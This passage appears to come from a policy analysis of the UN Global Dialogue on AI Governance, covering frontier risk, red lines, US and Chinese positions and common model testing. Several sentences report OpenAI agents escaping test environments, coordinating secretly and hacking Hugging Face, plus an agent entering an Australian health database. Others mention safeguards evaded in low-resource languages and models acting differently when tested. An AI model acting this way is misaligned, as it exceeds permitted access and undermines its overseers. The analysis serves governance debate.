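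Few governments discussed frontier risk in the safety session, which probably explains why the Co-Chairs did not report that governments were converging on it. Nobody in that session denied that the risk exists, so its absence from the four points probably reflects low priority more than open disagreement. The omission of independent testing and incident reporting is harder to explain. Latvia supported both, an adviser to the United Arab Emirates criticised the lack of shared incident reporting, and both co-chairs of the session included these measures in their conclusions.

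The omission could matter in 2027, when governments are due to agree on priority areas. A government that wants frontier risk to be one of them can cite the Secretary-General and the Scientific Panel, but not any of the four areas of convergence.

### What civil society wanted in the Summary

Five civil-society coalitions sent the Co-Chairs a different set of priorities before the Summary came out. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), dated 31 July, they asked for a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and deploying AI, and for the Summary to include their proposed bans, such as the one on AI that enhances biological or nuclear threats. The four points contain neither request, though they do reflect the coalitions' concern with capacity and human rights.

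The coalitions put that ban under human rights. For the safety cluster, they made recommendations on training data, deepfakes, gender-based violence and bias, and urged governments to look beyond technical safety. The read-out is therefore more explicit about one catastrophic risk than the Co-Chairs' four points are, but neither treats frontier AI as the main safety problem.

Some of the same groups met in Geneva the day after the Dialogue, with 180 participants, 19 of whom represented governments. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants in one session pressed for agreed red lines and for obligations on developers to keep their systems controllable. The second demand went further than anything the government speakers in the safety session had proposed on loss of control.

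Another session covered a planned Global South AI Safety Report. Its organisers argue that safety research has concentrated on what frontier models can do and neglected the conditions in which people use them. For instance, users can get around a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data. This already affects people who speak those languages, and it also matters for catastrophic misuse, because someone seeking help with biological weapons could avoid a safeguard that works only in English by using another language.

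### Preparations for New York

The President of the General Assembly appointed the two new Co-Chairs on 16 October 2026. ODET will take over coordinating the New York meeting from ITU and UNESCO, the UN agencies that ran the secretariat for Geneva. The United Nations has announced that the Scientific Panel's next annual report will inform the discussions, but its page on the meeting does not yet list any themes.

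The new Co-Chairs can therefore still give frontier risk a place of its own. In November the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, urged them in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) to use the Panel's work to guide both the consultations and the structure of the meeting. That would probably give frontier risk more attention than it received in the four points, but it would not guarantee a separate session, because the Panel's findings on children, languages and inequality would deserve one equally.

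There are also proposals for work before May. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a "Dialogue of Dialogues" approach that came out of Geneva, which would link existing governance initiatives and could help countries develop shared safety baselines. In the safety session, Costa Rica suggested that countries start with common terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reporting and tests in several languages. None of these measures is specific to frontier AI. Whether they would help with severe risks depends on details such as whether the risk categories include loss of control and whether developers would have to report dangerous failures discovered in testing before anyone was harmed.

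## Arguments for and against using the Dialogue to coordinate on AI safety

The case for using the Dialogue to coordinate on AI safety rests on four claims: severe harms from AI cross borders; rules that a few states write for everyone lack legitimacy and reach; only the Dialogue combines universal membership with a standing scientific panel; and the 2027 consultations could lead to a text that governments agree on. A reader could accept one or two of these claims and still prefer another forum. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, gives the fullest version of the argument.

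### Harms that cross borders

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Both incidents appear in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Neither was a catastrophe, but Australia could not have prevented the second by regulating its own AI developers, because OpenAI is an American company.

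Camelli and de Mooij point out that no global mechanism exists to assess such risks or share evidence about them, and they want the Dialogue to help build one. Yoshua Bengio warned the UN Security Council in September of a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). His warning supported international action in general, not the Dialogue specifically.

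Preventing a harm that crosses borders does not always require every country's help. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the Scientific Panel's report, the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. An agreement between these two countries would cover most frontier development, which an agreement among only the other 191 UN members would leave out. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the view of Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, that only a small number of companies and their home governments can slow development.

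Speakers at an expert meeting in Geneva argued that countries that buy AI, or supply its labour, energy and components, could use that leverage to bargain for safeguards, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They cited the coalition of smaller states and campaigners behind the ban on landmines. The United States, China and Russia never joined that ban, so the precedent is only partly encouraging.

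Detecting AI incidents is a better reason to involve every country, because any of them might be the first to notice a system misbehaving. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who attended the Geneva meeting, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that national and regional bodies cannot handle, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This would work better with 193 countries than with two, though it would not directly restrain American or Chinese developers.

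### What the United States and China want

The United States rejects UN governance of AI, though it has taken part in UN discussions of it. It proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and in August 2025 it let the resolution creating the Dialogue pass without a vote. A month later, the day before the Dialogue's launch, it declared its opposition at a Security Council debate, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the Scientific Panel's members.

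White House science adviser Michael Kratsios gave the US position that same month at the AI summit in New Delhi: "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) also reports the reason, that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back adoption. The White House also fears that rivals such as China and Russia would shape any global standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

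The United States sent a working-level delegation to Geneva. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), its speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, described AI as a transformative new industry with large benefits if people adopt it widely. Aneja and Gupta treat the United States as absent or peripheral, which fairly describes its influence on the meeting, but it did attend.

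The US might accept a narrow system for reporting incidents, since the State Department official whom Nextgov quoted in June opposed global standards but was open to coordination on real-world harms. But in September, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the US government probably sees consultations meant to produce common understandings as that kind of drift. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the Dialogue's creation, called winning over the US government "an extremely uphill task".

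China is friendlier to the UN. It does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In Geneva its ambassador spoke about unequal access, as the title of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026) shows. So China's support for the Dialogue does not by itself put frontier risk on the agenda.

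China is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Speakers at a policy meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and considered the organisation more about appearances than clear commitments. If it grows, it could compete with the Dialogue for the attention of developing countries.

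Meanwhile, the United States and China have started to deal with each other directly. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. These direct contacts may be a bigger problem for the UN Dialogue's supporters than American hostility to the UN, because they suggest that the countries with most of the computing power can discuss severe risks without the UN Dialogue.

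### Legitimacy and focus

Camelli and de Mooij argue that if a few governments and companies write the rules, those rules will reflect the balance of power among them. They count 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance. The think tank CFG told the UN that few of the decisions now shaping AI get any international democratic deliberation, and called the Dialogue a "unique universal forum" for changing that.

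Legitimacy also affects whether safety measures work. At the General Assembly in September, Pakistan backed calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). If the United States and China alone agreed to limit the training of larger models, the limit could keep every other country behind them. Those countries would have little reason to apply the limit to companies that moved to their territory.

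The usual objection is that a universal forum cannot stay focused. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warned that opening the AI summits to every country could dilute their focus and make agreement harder. It proposed instead a core group on advanced AI, potentially made up of 15 countries and the European Union, with the leading companies taking part. The Geneva safety session supports this concern, since only two of its 21 floor speakers concentrated on severe risk. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), which is sympathetic to the Dialogue, also says that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy makes agreement harder.

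But small forums can lose their focus too. In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues advised the summits to keep advanced AI at their core. At the Paris summit the next month, US Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios (2026) put it in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. A summit host can drop safety from the programme. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs would find that harder because safety is in the Dialogue's mandate, but they can still give it very little time.

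### A universal forum with its own scientists

According to the United Nations, Guterres presented the Dialogue at its launch as a place where every country has a seat, with the Panel as its source of evidence. No other forum combines universal participation with a source of scientific evidence. The AI summits have had a scientific report to draw on, but their hosts choose whom to invite.

It is less clear that one institution should do both jobs. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which is about scientific reports and predates the Dialogue, argues that no single process could be inclusive, fast and technically deep. It proposes that the UN copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which works in cycles of five to seven years and has governments approve each summary line by line. Independent scientists elsewhere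 would write a faster annual report on advanced AI.

The General Assembly chose independent experts and yearly reports instead. This gives up the political commitment that comes from line-by-line approval, but it has made the UN quicker than Pouget and colleagues expected. By September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face attack, the Panel had published a brief on AI agents that covered it. Governments could recover some of the lost commitment by using the Dialogue to respond to the Panel's findings, though they are not required to.

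Excluding military AI also weakens the Dialogue. Aneja and Gupta found that AI in warfare was largely missing from it. However, Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes military AI as too politicised for multilateral progress, so including it might have stopped governments from agreeing on anything.

The Security Council can discuss subjects that the Dialogue cannot. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. It can also adopt binding decisions, but the United States and China could each veto them.

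### From consultations to an agreed text

Camelli and de Mooij propose a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes that governments would negotiate and send to the General Assembly. Only the first annex, a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, focuses on frontier safety. It would contain a common way to test frontier models, shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and basic transparency requirements. The other five annexes cover information integrity, access to computing power, AI in public services, compatible regulation and coordination between institutions.

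Under the proposed 24-month schedule, governments would spend six months on consultations and endorsing the annexes, a year on thematic discussions and six months on drafting. The Geneva meeting was supposed to settle the structure, but the Co-Chairs' four areas of convergence do not mention such a roadmap. The mandate also provides for consultations in 2027, not negotiations. A full set of annexes therefore looks unlikely by May, though governments could still name frontier evaluation as a priority and leave the drafting for later.

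Nothing governments agree on at the Dialogue will be binding. Aneja and Gupta consider this a basic flaw, because researchers and civil-society groups have already documented many of the harms but action is missing. Supporters can reply that voluntary agreements sometimes lead to binding ones. Companies made voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Velasco and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits.

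In Seoul, however, the companies made the promises. Oweke complained to Stokel-Walker that technology companies call for governments to act together on safety but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. Oweke also noted governments need not wait for the Dialogue, since any of them can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time.

Some critics want the Dialogue to be more than an annual conversation. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn’t Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* calls for a few workstreams, each with a named steward, and a regular reporting cycle. The Co-Chairs could probably arrange much of this informally. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that the UN should oversee the supply of frontier AI, and notes that nuclear safeguards looked politically impossible in 1953, four years before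 the International Atomic Energy Agency began work. The Dialogue could discuss setting up a similar agency for AI, but it could not do that agency's work itself.

### Two kinds of red line

Other advocates want outright prohibitions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 and signed by more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations, urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains the reasoning. It argues for international agreement in general and does not mention the Dialogue. The next Dialogue meeting is four months after the Call's deadline.

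The article separates limits on what people may do with AI, such as a ban on mass surveillance, from limits on what an AI system may do, such as a ban on self-replication. Under a ban on self-replication, a system must not copy itself without human approval, even if someone tells it to. Most of the red lines against loss of control restrict the system. Those against catastrophic misuse often do too, for example by requiring a model to refuse any request for help with biological weapons.

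Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls, on human rights grounds, for bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems designed to manipulate or exploit people. It recommends that the Co-Chairs include red lines in the Dialogue's official outcome and continue work on them between meetings, and that the Scientific Panel prioritise evidence on high-risk uses. The Global South Alliance (2026), a civil-society coalition, told the UN that agreed definitions of red lines would be a critical outcome of the first Dialogue.

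Both lists include mass surveillance and social scoring, and the civil-society coalitions that wrote to the Co-Chairs after Geneva classified a ban on AI that enhances biological or nuclear threats as a human rights issue. A joint text is therefore conceivable.

The difficulties differ, though. Governments can already apply human rights law to surveillance, but many would have to give up their own surveillance practices. A ban on dangerous behaviour by AI systems would mainly constrain a few companies, but regulators would face the technical problem of defining that behaviour precisely enough to test for it. Self-replication may be definable, but "power-seeking" is much harder to define, since a system that requests more computing power to finish a legitimate task could seem to qualify. Developers would then have to show that their systems will not behave in the banned ways, and the OECD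 site's article concludes that for many current language models they probably cannot. Supporters see this as a reason to require safer designs, but governments that want rapid adoption may refuse to sign because of it.

### The other forums

The Dialogue's competitors are smaller, and most have more technical expertise or more direct access to developers.

| Forum | Who takes part | Contribution to frontier safety | Main gap |
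|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU in January 2025 | Research and testing | China was not a member |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites, and companies | Declarations and company commitments | Focus changes with the host |
| G7 | Seven wealthy democracies, the EU and guests | Reporting framework for developers, talks on sharing incidents | China is not a member |
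| US–China talks | Two governments | Channel for AI incidents | Other countries have no part |
| White House Accord | US companies and the White House | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary, and limited to one country |
| The Dialogue | All UN members and non-state groups | Wide political support for shared measures | Cannot test models or enforce rules |

The safety institutes are the most natural place to develop tests, though China's absence is a serious drawback. G7 members updated their reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' statements in June did not mention the process behind it.

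US–China talks could cover the most computing power. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise limiting the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and leaving export controls out. Even that may be hard to organise, because neither government has one body clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

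In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, US companies voluntarily commit to setting up internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors. This could change practices at the leading American developers sooner than anything at the UN. But the accord is between the White House and American companies, so other governments have no part in it.

Many people would rather divide the work among forums than choose one. Velasco and colleagues saw the summits as an "agile complement" to the UN Dialogue, which was then still a plan. At a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, one speaker compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. On this view, smaller groups do the technical work and the Dialogue gives it legitimacy. This arrangement is sensible as long as the Dialogue can also influence the technical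 work. If a few countries finish a standard and then bring it to the UN for approval, Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping would still apply.

### A common test baseline

In Geneva, Guterres called for common baselines. This is similar to governments requiring every frontier model to undergo the same minimum tests before release, which would cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

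Someone would first have to decide which models to test. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds rough agreement on a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, combined with capabilities well beyond earlier models. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would require testing under the lower figure but not the upper one. Governments would also have to revise the threshold as developers learn to do more with less computation.

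The safety institutes and technical standards bodies would be best placed to draft the tests, because some of the work needs secret information about weapons and nearly all of it needs access to unreleased models. Camelli and de Mooij propose that the Scientific Panel define evaluation protocols and recommend benchmarks, but this seems to go beyond the Panel's mandate, which forbids it to prescribe policy. The Panel could still report on whether existing tests work, including whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

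The Dialogue could contribute most to the agreement. In the 2027 consultations, governments could make common testing a priority area, list the dangers that tests should cover and ask for tests in more languages. If the United States firmly refused, these points would be left out of the common understandings. A majority could still pass a General Assembly resolution, but American developers could ignore it in the United States.

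National bodies and developers would run the safety tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluation agreements with five leading developers, and in China the Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires testing for extreme risks before release. The Dialogue has no laboratory, no right to access models and no new money from the UN's regular budget. It could ask testers to share their results with countries that have no testing institute.

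Enforcement would also be national. The EU already places legal obligations on the most capable general-purpose models, while the US framework for giving the government early access to them is voluntary. A smaller country could, without the UN's permission, refuse to let its ministries buy a model that had not passed the tests. But few developers would change a model for one small customer, so the country would need a test that other buyers also recognised.
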